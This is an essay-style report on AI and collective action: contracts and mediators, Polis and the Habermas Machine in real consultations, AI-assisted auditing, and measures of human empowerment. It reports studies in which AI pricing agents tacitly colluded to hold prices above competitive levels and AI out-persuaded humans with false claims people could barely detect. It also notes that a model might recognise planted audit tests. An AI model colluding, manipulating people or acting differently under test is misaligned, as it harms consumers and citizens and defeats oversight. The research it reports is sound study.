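One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate get 2 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Defecting is therefore better whatever the other player does. If the players sign a contract under which a defector gives the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator yields 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating yields 2, so cooperation becomes the better choice.

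A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. If both players let it decide for them, it cooperates on behalf of both, but if only one does, it defects for that player. As with a conditional pledge, nobody risks being the only one to cooperate.

Contracts and mediators worked best. Repeated play can also sustain cooperation in theory, if the chance of another round is at least 50% and a player who defects once loses the other's cooperation for good. But in the experiments it worked much less well when partners kept changing. Cooperation increased when Tewolde and colleagues let successful strategies spread through the population. It collapsed in Willis and colleagues' large groups, which had no such mechanisms.

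Tenants could sign such contracts because courts would enforce them. Duvenaud's polities have no court, so they would need another way to make promises binding.

### Agents that keep prices high

Some groups cooperate at everyone else's expense. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) describes experiments in which two AI agents set prices for competing firms. Each agent had instructions to maximise long-term profit and could see the other's past prices. They couldn't exchange messages and had no instructions to collude, but they quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers inserted a worry about price wars into an agent's reasoning, that agent set even higher prices. An August 2026 update reports that the results hold with GPT-5.2.

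In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for conditions that break collusion between AI agents, mostly using the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted one | 10% |
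| Two agents with unequal market data | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |

More sellers and greater differences between them generally weakened collusion, but a difference in model size hardly mattered, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Fish and colleagues found that prices stayed high even when firms used different pricing agents, so variety is not a reliable safeguard against collusion. Keppo and colleagues think their finding about data supports the theory behind the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords. The case targeted information sharing between competitors.

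### When every agent contacts everyone

Easy communication creates another collective action problem, because each message takes up somebody's attention. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers' agents look for contractors. AI helped match customers with suitable contractors while few people used it. Once every customer had an agent, contractors received five times as many requests and their response rate fell from 48% to 2%. They sent about a fifth as many replies as before, and net welfare dropped by 88%.

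Introducing prices recovered most of the loss, because customers no longer had to message everyone to show how much they wanted a job done. This was only a simulation, and contractors with better agents might answer more requests. But Willis and colleagues mention a real case in which AI companies' programs, competing to download training data, overwhelmed some small code-hosting websites.

Charging for messages would favour people with money. A landlord who charged for applications would get fewer frivolous ones, but also fewer from poor tenants. Giving everyone a small free allowance of messages might be fairer, as long as nobody could pose as several people.

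### Which groups are likely to benefit

AI should help most when people want the same thing, haven't found each other and can sign a contract that a court will enforce, as with fifty tenants who have the same broken boiler. It helps much less when a homeowner holds out for more, or when strangers share a resource with no rules for using it. It could make an arms race worse if diplomats become better at issuing threats than at checking promises.

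Even good coordination may not protect a group that has nothing valuable to withhold. Duvenaud imagines monkeys living in a forest beside a growing city, with loyal human representatives to defend their interests. The monkeys can contribute little to the city's economy, and eventually they have to sell the forest.

Small groups of sellers may benefit from better agents before large groups of customers do. If three landlords' pricing agents behaved like those in Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the landlords could keep rents high without meeting or signing anything. To act together, their thousand tenants would need a way to find each other, as well as a contract and a court to enforce it.

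## Whether AI-assisted deliberation changes decisions or only lends them legitimacy

Deliberation is structured discussion in which people exchange reasons before they decide or advise. Supporters of AI-assisted deliberation want to extend it from small meetings to thousands of people, which they hope will give citizens more control over what governments do. But citizens who agree on a policy still have to get officials to carry it out. The danger is that officials will collect thousands of opinions, do what they had already planned and call the result democratic.

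### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in Britain, mostly on groups of about five people. Given a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, a group goes through these steps:

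1. Each participant privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model drafts a set of candidate statements that might express the group's common ground.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks the best candidates. Near-identical statements don't split the vote.
5. Participants rank the statements they are shown and write criticisms of the winner.
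6. The models use the criticisms to produce revised statements. Participants rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

A round takes about 15 minutes. To compare the machine with people, the researchers randomly picked one member of each of 75 groups to mediate and offered them a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than a good facilitator.

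Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, and this gap grew by about eight points. That is equivalent to a group moving from a 70–30 split to 74–26, with a net one person in 25 changing sides. Agreement did not grow in groups that only read each other's opinions. But views converged similarly in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may have contributed more than the AI.

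The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. The participants heard no expert testimony, and no official had agreed to use the results.

There has been little evidence since then, despite the attention the machine received. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) still calls for tests in real settings. The most similar later trial used a different design. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 225 groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide money among charities, sometimes with an AI facilitator in the chat. The facilitator did not significantly increase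 agreement, but most groups agreed so closely without it that there was little room for improvement.

Participants preferred having the facilitator anyway, even though it gave them no more say. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before. The facilitator also changed where the money went. With one version, groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less than groups without AI did. Transcripts suggest that the AI repeated unusual proposals in its summaries, which made them seem more authoritative. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

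*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI would facilitate it. Sceptics of AI were especially reluctant, so their views could be missing from the result.

### Polis

Polis is an open-source platform that replaces discussion with voting. Participants write short statements, and others vote to agree, disagree or pass. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the software stores the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then groups people who voted similarly and looks for statements likely to win approval both inside and outside each group.

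Polis scores a statement's "group-informed consensus" roughly by multiplying the groups' approval rates. Suppose a conversation about housing has 800 tenants in one group and 200 landlords in the other.

| Statement | Tenants who agree | Landlords who agree | Everyone who agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze rents for two years | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Trade longer leases for faster repairs | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 |

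Polis would rank the second statement first even though fewer people support it. This stops the larger group from outvoting the smaller one. It also favours demands that burden nobody very much, which officials may already be happy to grant.

### A test of leverage

A consultation always gives people some voice. Whether it gives them leverage, the power to make officials change course, depends on four questions:

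- Who set the question?
- Was anyone bound to act on the result?
- Did the decision differ from what officials already intended?
- Could participants impose a cost if officials ignored them?

The table applies these questions to five consultations, and the details follow.

| Consultation | Who set the question | Bound to act? | Different from existing plans? | Cost of ignoring participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
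| vTaiwan on Uber, 2015 | Three ministries | No | Probably in part | Protest, elections |
| Taiwan's assembly on online fraud, 2024 | Digital ministry | No | Unclear | Elections |
| Engaged California on wildfire recovery, 2025 | State, with residents' input | No | Not shown | Elections |
| Bowling Green, Kentucky, 2025 | County government | No | Not shown | Elections |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | Anthropic | No | Slightly | Bad publicity |

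### Taiwan

vTaiwan is a consultation process that civic-minded programmers created with the Taiwanese government. In 2015 three ministries asked it to take on Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. According to *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023), Polis at first showed two opposing camps, but as more people joined, several points of agreement emerged. Audrey Tang, who helped run the process and later became digital minister, took these points into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts. The talks led to new regulations.

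The rules, issued in 2016, let licensed taxis work through apps without being painted yellow if passengers could see the estimated fare and the driver's rating. But the legislature raised the maximum fine for unlicensed transport that December, and Uber suspended its service in February 2017. It returned two months later, working with licensed car-hire firms.

App-based taxis were a real change, so vTaiwan probably influenced the outcome. But the government was also under other pressure. In 2014 students had occupied Taiwan's parliament for more than three weeks over a trade deal with China, and vTaiwan grew out of that movement. The government had just seen what could happen when it ignored people. The taxi drivers and Uber could also make trouble on their own. *Conversation Networks* (2025) calls the facilitated meetings before and after the Polis vote just as vital as the software. People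 have since used Polis in vTaiwan on dozens of issues, with more than 200,000 participants in total, but ministries can still reject the participants' conclusions.

Taiwan's assembly on online fraud had a faster result. In March 2024 the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen numbers and selected about 450 people to represent the population. They met online in small groups moderated by software from Stanford. They backed requiring platforms to verify advertisers and to share the losses when they carried fraudulent adverts. In July the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with both measures.

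This is the closest match between recommendation and law among the five cases, but it is weak evidence that the assembly changed officials' minds. Taiwan had already imposed similar duties for investment adverts in 2023, and the ministry chose the subject. The assembly may have mattered more as protection against lobbying. A minister who tells Facebook that randomly chosen citizens want it to pay for fraud is harder to accuse of censorship than one acting alone. That would be useful even if she had wanted the law all along, though the participants would then have helped her pass it without changing her decision.

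### California and Kentucky

California opened its Engaged California programme in February 2025, a month after wildfires destroyed parts of Los Angeles. Residents first rated and could comment on ten topics listed by the state, Jackson reported for California Black Media. Engaged California's *What we heard* states that over 900 people took part and that consensus "lets you inform what actions state or local officials take". Participants cast 3,977 votes on 19 policy options, an average of about 209 per option.

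Los Angeles wildfire survivors had five priorities: burying power lines, improving water supplies for firefighting, keeping communications working in a disaster, cataloguing financial help and guiding people through permits. The California Office of Data and Innovation's *LA wildfire survivors align on action plan to rebuild* lists government actions in these areas, including $3 billion in federal assistance and building permits within 30 days. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald claims the plan is "visibly shaping decisions".

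The dates make that hard to accept for some of the actions. The list includes clearing the debris within six months of the January fires, but residents were still deliberating in August. Governor Gavin Newsom also began waiving permit rules in January, before the platform opened. The state's announcement doesn't date most of the other actions. To show that residents influenced its decisions, the state would have to name something that officials added, dropped or spent more on after hearing from them. The programme's next subject is what the state should do about the economic effects of AI, which could be a better test because people's interests conflict more on that subject.

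Bowling Green's consultation was much larger. In early 2025 Warren County, which includes the city, used Polis to ask what the area should be like in 2050. *BG 2050*, in the Bowling Green Daily News, explained that any adult who lived, worked or spent time there could take part anonymously. *We Asked. You answered*, the public report, counts 7,890 residents and 1,034,868 votes in 33 days. That is about 131 votes each from some 5% of the county's population. Participants chose to take part, so their votes can't establish what the other 95% wanted.

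Google's Sensemaker, an AI tool, sorted almost 4,000 ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Volunteers in eight groups then combined the results with their own ideas, and a consultancy merged the groups' reports. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), which went to the county's governing body that April, recommends nine broad initiatives, one of which includes developing the riverfront. In Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?*, the head of the county government said that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront had been positive.

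The volunteers had wide discretion to substitute their own priorities. The public report highlighted roads, traffic, public transport and the arts. The plan covers some of this, but its first initiative is to coordinate storytelling about the region, and storytelling was the subject of one of the eight groups. The plan may yet affect what people can build and where, because Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026) calls it the basis for a new comprehensive plan. A fair test would be whether the county funds something popular that its leaders had not wanted. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that 83% of residents surveyed expected the AI-generated report to lead to a better plan. That figure comes from the tool's supplier and measures trust in the process, not its effect on decisions.

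### Public input at an AI company

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to use Polis to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. They cast about 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model, and found that about half of it overlapped in meaning with the company's own. An experimental model trained on the public version showed less social bias in tests than one trained on the company's version, and performed about as well on language and maths.

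Anthropic didn't adopt the public constitution for its products. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, about respecting disability rights. Most consultations can't be shown to have changed anything, and this one can, but the company chose the change. Participants had no vote on the rest, and unhappy participants could do little more than complain or use another chatbot.

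### Approval without power

Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on housing policy for the US government, described this problem in 1969. Her "ladder of citizen participation" has eight rungs, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She classed consultation, the fourth rung, as tokenism when nothing guarantees that officials will act on what they hear, because they can then claim to have considered everyone while only some people benefit. All five consultations fit that description, although Taiwan's came closest to partnership, the sixth rung.

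Supporters reply that visible agreement makes people harder to ignore. A mayor who privately learns that most residents want the riverfront redeveloped can still claim that the public is divided. Once the county has published that 80% want it, her opponents can quote the figure at the next election. Residents also learn that others agree with them, which may make it safer to act, as with the conditional pledges described earlier.

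France tested this argument without AI. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a citizens' convention on climate "without filter". The convention's 150 members made 149 proposals in 2020, and the government then dropped or weakened many of them. In 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. Breaking such a public promise embarrassed the government, but not enough to make it comply.

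Publicity therefore seems to help most when people already have some other power over officials. A county's voters can turn agreement into an election issue, and Taiwan's protesters had shown they could bring parliament to a halt. Governments could also bind themselves in advance. In 2018, Ireland held a referendum on its citizens' assembly's proposal to allow abortion, and the vote settled the matter. Governments could make a weaker commitment to publish existing plans before a consultation and explain every rejected recommendation afterwards, which would at least let outsiders answer the third question in the test. However, if a government no longer needed its citizens' work or feared their votes, accurate information about their opinions might mostly help it to manage them.

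Looking for agreement can also weaken the people who most need to disagree. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews critics' argument that AI systems built to maximise consensus turn political conflicts into technical ones. In the housing example, the main conflict would be over the rent freeze, but Polis would rank it below the deal on repairs. Tenants who wanted the freeze might do better to organise than to deliberate. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) points out that participants in the Habermas Machine can't interact directly, which gives them little chance to organise. People who meet in a town hall can swap phone numbers and form a tenants' union.

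### The power of whoever runs the mediator

The organiser of a consultation can influence it without falsifying votes, by choosing the question, deciding whom to invite and writing the statements people see first. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, treats the platform's developer and the organiser as shaping the result alongside the participants.

Views can also disappear when AI summarises them. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, and had several models summarise them. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours using AI in this way but accepts that summaries under-represent minorities and depend on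 the order in which the model receives opinions.

The Habermas Machine did better at representing minorities. They made up 29% of its divided groups on average, and its first statements weighted their opinions at 29%. After participants criticized these drafts, the weight rose to 36%. The chance to object to a draft probably helped, and the small groups probably did too, since one dissenter among five is hard to overlook.

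Tessler and colleagues suggest keeping groups small by splitting 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, then combining the tables' statements in two further rounds. Residents could inspect the statements from each round. But if 10% of residents hold a minority view and residents are assigned to tables at random, about 35 tables will have nobody who holds it (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), and most of the rest will have only one or two people who do. If each table's statement narrowly leaves the view out, the final statement would omit it too, even though 100 people hold it.

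An AI mediator could also try to change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who picked the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans.

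AI seems to have won by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People could barely tell when its claims were false. When participants could give away a £1 bonus, AI raised the average donation by 21p, while professional fundraisers raised it by 7p.

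When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is reassuring about a single chat, but less so about a consultation that ends with a vote, because participants would vote while the effect was strongest. These systems were instructed to persuade, and an AI mediator should not be, but participants would struggle to tell if the organiser quietly changed its instructions.

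Hackenburg and colleagues think it is hard to predict who would gain from such persuasion. It could give more power to whoever can afford the best systems, or to the companies that decide which positions their models promote. If it became cheap and widely available, it could instead help small charities and activists compete with richer rivals. In a public consultation, a body independent of the officials could run the mediator and publish its instructions along with the original opinions. Opponents could run the same opinions through another model and see whether that produced a different "consensus".

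## Whether regulators, auditors and watchdogs with AI can keep up with firms run by AI

A county can publish a plan that its residents support and then ignore it, and few residents have time to check. Regulators, auditors, journalists and civic groups check on their behalf. If AI made these watchdogs much better at checking, they could protect millions of people who have no delegate and don't belong to a tenants' union, but the companies and departments they watch will have AI too.

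### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that penalties deter people in proportion to the chance of getting caught. On this view, a firm that cares only about money breaks a rule when:

gain > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose a letting company can save £100,000 by skipping repairs to a building's boilers and faking one safety certificate, and the fine for doing so is £1 million. If an inspector reads a random 2% of records and always recognises a fake, the expected fine is only £20,000, so cheating is profitable. If AI lets her read 60%, the expected fine rises to £600,000, and the company would expect to lose money by cheating.

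The company could respond by using its own AI to bury the certificate among many more records, or to write explanations so plausible that the inspector drops the case.

| Situation | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector reads 2% of records | 2% | £20,000 | Yes |
| AI lets her read 60% | 60% | £600,000 | No |
| The firm then produces ten times as many records | 6% | £60,000 | Yes |
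| Same records as before, but excuses defeat half of her cases | 30% | £300,000 | No |
| Twice as many records, and excuses defeat four cases in five | 6% | £60,000 | Yes |

The third row is based on the assumption that the inspector can read only as much as before. That limit seems unlikely to last, because reading is one of the cheapest things AI does. Convincing excuses are probably a bigger problem, since disproving one may require sending someone to look at the boiler.

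AI also helps less against firms that cheat often than the table suggests, because wider checking matters most when breaches are rare. If the company faked 50 certificates, a 2% sample would already have a 64% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.98^50).

The inspector's AI also produces false alarms. Suppose it reads 600,000 records, of which 600 are fake. If it catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the inspector gets 540 fake records mixed in with about 6,000 genuine ones. At half an hour each, sorting them would take one person nearly two years.

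### Checking private records without publishing them

Inspectors often can't see the records that matter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that AI companies face less rigorous outside scrutiny than food supply chains or corporate accounts do. It argues that publishing more information won't be enough, because many safety details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

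Structured transparency is an arrangement that lets an overseer check specific facts in private data without seeing the rest. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, suggest that such tools could support outside audits of AI. Forethought would use them on public institutions as well. In its more ambitious design:

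1. The institution regularly deposits its internal records in a secure system that the oversight body controls. No person can normally read them.
2. AI collects what the institution tells the public, such as press releases, budgets and regulatory filings.
3. It compares the two, looking for false claims and for decisions that broke normal procedure.
4. It investigates possible problems further and passes only serious, well-supported ones to a human.
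5. The system releases its findings but not the underlying records.

Forethought gives the British Post Office scandal as an example of what this might have prevented. Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed shortfalls in branch accounts that didn't exist. Between 2000 and 2014, 736 people who ran branches were prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting, according to JUSTICE's *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was reliable, while Fujitsu, which supplied the software, kept a log of known errors. Software that compared the Post Office's claims with Fujitsu's log could have raised the alarm years earlier.

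It would have needed Fujitsu's records, though, and a law that covered only the Post Office might not have reached a private contractor. Somebody would also have had to act on the alarm. The magazine Computer Weekly reported the problem in 2009, but Parliament didn't overturn the convictions as a group until 2024. Connected by Data's *What does the Post Office scandal teach us about data and AI* (2024) points out that each victim had heard that nobody else was having trouble. The victims made progress only after finding each other and organising.

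Confidential monitoring is a related design for two parties who both want proof. Suppose a retailer wants to know that its supplier uses no forced labour, but the supplier won't reveal where it buys its cloth. They hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor reads all the supplier's data and asks for anything that seems to be missing. It then gives both sides its answers, tells them how much it trusts the data, and deletes its copy.

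*Auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes an attempt to build something similar. An open-source language model runs inside a trusted execution environment, the tamper-resistant hardware proposed earlier for AI mediators, and carries out only commands that both parties have approved. This protects the supplier's secrets, but it can't show that the records are true. A supplier with good AI could invent a whole set of consistent invoices. Forethought thinks the useful versions of confidential monitoring are technically difficult, partly because the auditor would have to recognise counterfeit data.

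Oversight of public institutions faces the same problem if officials manipulate what they deposit. A false accusation could ruin a department's reputation, so Forethought suggests letting the department submit further evidence. Forethought thinks current models are reliable enough for the basic comparison, but they might raise too many false alarms when checking huge volumes of data.

The political obstacle may be larger, because regular access to internal records would probably need new laws, which the affected institutions would have strong reasons to oppose. Forethought suggests starting with bodies that already have access. In the United States, for example, an inspector general could use AI to check whether an agency had good reasons for withholding documents from the public. Developers could also test their tools on public records from old scandals, such as Enron's emails.

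### What supervisors already do

The largest published successes come from catching fraud against governments. The US Treasury said it prevented or recovered more than $4 billion in fraud and improper payments in the 2024 financial year, up from about $650 million the year before. It credited $1 billion of this to machine learning that spots cheque fraud. These are the Treasury's own figures, and it is hard to know how much it would have recovered anyway. In France, the tax authority used AI on aerial photographs to find more than 20,000 undeclared swimming pools in nine départements, worth about €10 million in tax.

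Results against companies are smaller. The US Securities and Exchange Commission screens corporate accounts for signs that managers have slightly inflated their earnings. The first two cases from this screening, in 2020, brought in $5 million from one company and $1.5 million from another. Switzerland's competition authority opened a case against road builders in 2013 after a statistical screen found suspicious patterns in their bids, and it fined eight firms about 5 million francs in 2016. Both screens worked because the regulators already had the data, and neither needed anything like a modern language model.

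Private auditors are adopting AI too, but they may not know whether it helps. In 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council reviewed the six largest audit firms and found that they weren't formally measuring how their automated tools affected audit quality.

AI can help journalists and civic groups read the data they obtain, but it can't make governments release it, and these groups usually have to fight for it. Speakers at mySociety's *How Access to Information can help us understand AI decision making* described using information requests to uncover algorithms that governments had kept hidden. One speaker was from Lighthouse Reports, which obtained the model Rotterdam had used to predict welfare fraud, so it could test how the model scored different people.

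### The power to look inside an AI company

Whether outsiders can inspect the companies that build the most capable AI depends mostly on a few new laws and promises.

| Law or promise | What outsiders can see | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Whatever a yearly audit reasonably requires | Signed in July; audits begin in 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Whatever the company agrees to show | Signed in September; criteria for auditors due by 2028 |
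| California AB 1405 | Nothing new, but auditors must register | Signed in September; register due by 2029 |
| EU AI Act | Documents and the model itself, if the Commission demands them | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Embedded evaluators | Whatever Anthropic and OpenAI allow | Promised in September |

Illinois has the strictest American law. It applies the audit rule to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars auditors' pay from depending on their findings. It gives them access to all reasonably necessary materials, though the company can require auditors to read these on its premises and take no notes.

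Each developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds for what counts as dangerous, and the auditor checks only whether the developer follows it. The public sees a redacted report. Journalists can't get incident reports or the auditor's working papers through freedom of information requests, because both are exempt.

The fines are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. By Becker's reasoning, a developer that would gain $10 million by skipping a safety test would skip it even if the auditor were certain to notice. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is up to €600 million. The European Commission can also run its own tests on a model, demand its source code and order the company to withdraw the model from the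 market.

Under California's SB 813, a state agency must decide who qualifies as an expert auditor, but no company has to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). A second law, AB 1405, will bar unregistered auditors from conducting audits connected with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the two laws as a first step towards mandatory audits.

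Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company every day could see more than yearly auditors, and see it sooner. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting such evaluators in, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. But they would be there at the company's invitation, which it could withdraw if they found something embarrassing.

The Illinois law deals with catastrophes, which are incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. If a company's AI agents quietly overcharged a million tenants, its auditor would have no reason to look. To catch that kind of harm, regulators will have to use consumer and competition law, and will need access to the records of the firms that use AI as well as those that build it.

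### Money and computing power

AI companies can pay engineers far more than any regulator can and run far more computers, but the regulator doesn't have to match them. It can choose which records to examine, whereas a firm that lies has to keep all of its records consistent. It can also require records in a format that software can read easily, as Illinois does for developers' summaries of their risk assessments. Legislators can raise the fines for breaches that are hard to detect. Illinois also lets its agency charge large developers for the cost of running the scheme, so taxpayers don't have to fund it.

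This reply works well for paperwork but is weaker on whether a new model is dangerous, because the people best able to judge that often work for the company that built it.

### Whose AI the watchdog uses

A regulator that uses Claude to investigate Anthropic depends on the company it is investigating. Anthropic could change or withdraw the model, and nobody outside the company could be sure that Claude assessed Anthropic as strictly as other companies. Open models avoid most of this problem. They are a short time behind closed models, but that matters little for tasks such as comparing invoices with bank statements.

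The regulator could also plant fake breaches among real records and see which models find them. If Claude missed more of the breaches planted in Anthropic's files than in OpenAI's, the regulator would know not to use Claude to check Anthropic. A model might still recognise the test, so using several models from different suppliers would be safer.

### Who pays the auditor

Auditors who depend on a company for their income have a reason to please it. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, some factories instead got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid a fixed fee from a central pool, and other inspectors rechecked part of the auditor's work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit,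 and the factories then polluted less.

Illinois and California both let the company choose and pay its auditor but forbid payment that depends on the result. The Gujarat experiment suggests that ban isn't enough, because an auditor with a fixed fee still wants next year's contract. An earlier draft of California's AB 1405 would have barred auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting a job there during the audit.

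Companies have also influenced the rules. BSA, a software trade group, welcomed late changes to SB 813 that removed a proposed state safety commission and a requirement that the state write minimum standards. But the industry didn't get everything. Under an early draft included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. In the final law, an audit is only one piece of evidence. OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. That may mean that the rules are too easy to satisfy, or that the company would rather follow one set of rules than a different set in each state.

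### When the state turns the tools on citizens

A government that can check a million company records can also check as many benefit claims, and it may prefer to because poor people rarely hire lawyers. Elzayn and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the US tax agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the agency didn't collect data on race. Most of the gap arose among people claiming a tax credit for low earners, who can be audited cheaply by post.

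False alarms do far more damage when governments accuse people of fraud than they do in the letting company's files. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan used software to accuse people of unemployment fraud. The state later reviewed about 22,000 cases that the software had decided alone and found that 93% were wrong. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and some lost their homes. It had relied partly on a risk model that counted foreign nationality against parents.

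Public Law Project's *How can government avoid the next Horizon scandal* warns that Britain's expanding use of AI to detect fraud could cause another widespread computer-based scandal. JUSTICE notes that the benefits system has detailed information about claimants, but people who want to hold it to account can see very little of how it works. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes the government's response, a public register of its algorithms. Campaigners can use the register to find systems to investigate, but it doesn't help claimants whose payments have stopped.

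Stronger protections would include having a human decide before any penalty is imposed, and giving the accused access to the evidence and to legal aid. These cost money and slow the system down, so a government short of cash will be tempted to drop them. In the Netherlands, a lawyer, journalists and two persistent members of parliament took several years to expose what had happened to the parents. The government resigned in January 2021, weeks after a parliamentary inquiry condemned it and two months before an election.

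## How to measure whether AI tools expand or erode human agency

The Dutch parents knew something had gone wrong when their payments stopped, but people who lose influence through a tool they like may not notice the loss. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux says it could feel like "a convenience, a relief".

Satisfaction and productivity are poor measures of agency. Suppose a housing officer decides 10 applications a day. With software that recommends a decision on each, she gets through 40 and goes home on time. If she accepts every recommendation, she is four times as productive and probably happier, but the software makes all the decisions. An officer who lets the software handle easy cases and spends longer on the hard ones could have the same figures. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out whether the results still depend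 on what the officer thinks.

### Counting a person's options

In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of how far an agent's actions determine what happens next. They called it empowerment and defined it as the maximum mutual information between actions and later states:

empowerment = max I(A; S), where I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the action, S is the later state and H is uncertainty in bits. I(A; S) measures how much knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the state. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose among its actions.

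Suppose a tenant can accept a rent increase, offer less, refuse or give notice. If each reply leads to a different result, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Now suppose an assistant writes her letters and changes every lower offer to an acceptance and every refusal to a notice to leave. Her four actions then lead to only two results, so her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If the landlord picked one of the four results at random regardless of what she wrote, her empowerment would be zero, even though all four results could still happen.

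Empowerment doesn't depend on what a person wants, so an assistant could try to increase it without guessing her goals. Du and colleagues (2020) and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained assistants on approximations of it. But ignoring her goals also limits the measure, because it gives a choice among four damp flats 2 bits and a choice between two good ones only 1.

These experiments mostly involved one assistant and one user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. In their simulations, a user and a bystander walk to changing goals on a small grid while an assistant moves boxes to help the user. The bystander counts as disempowered if its actions affect the next three steps less than they would with an assistant that acts at random. Each row of the table shows how often this happened in 100 random layouts.

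| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

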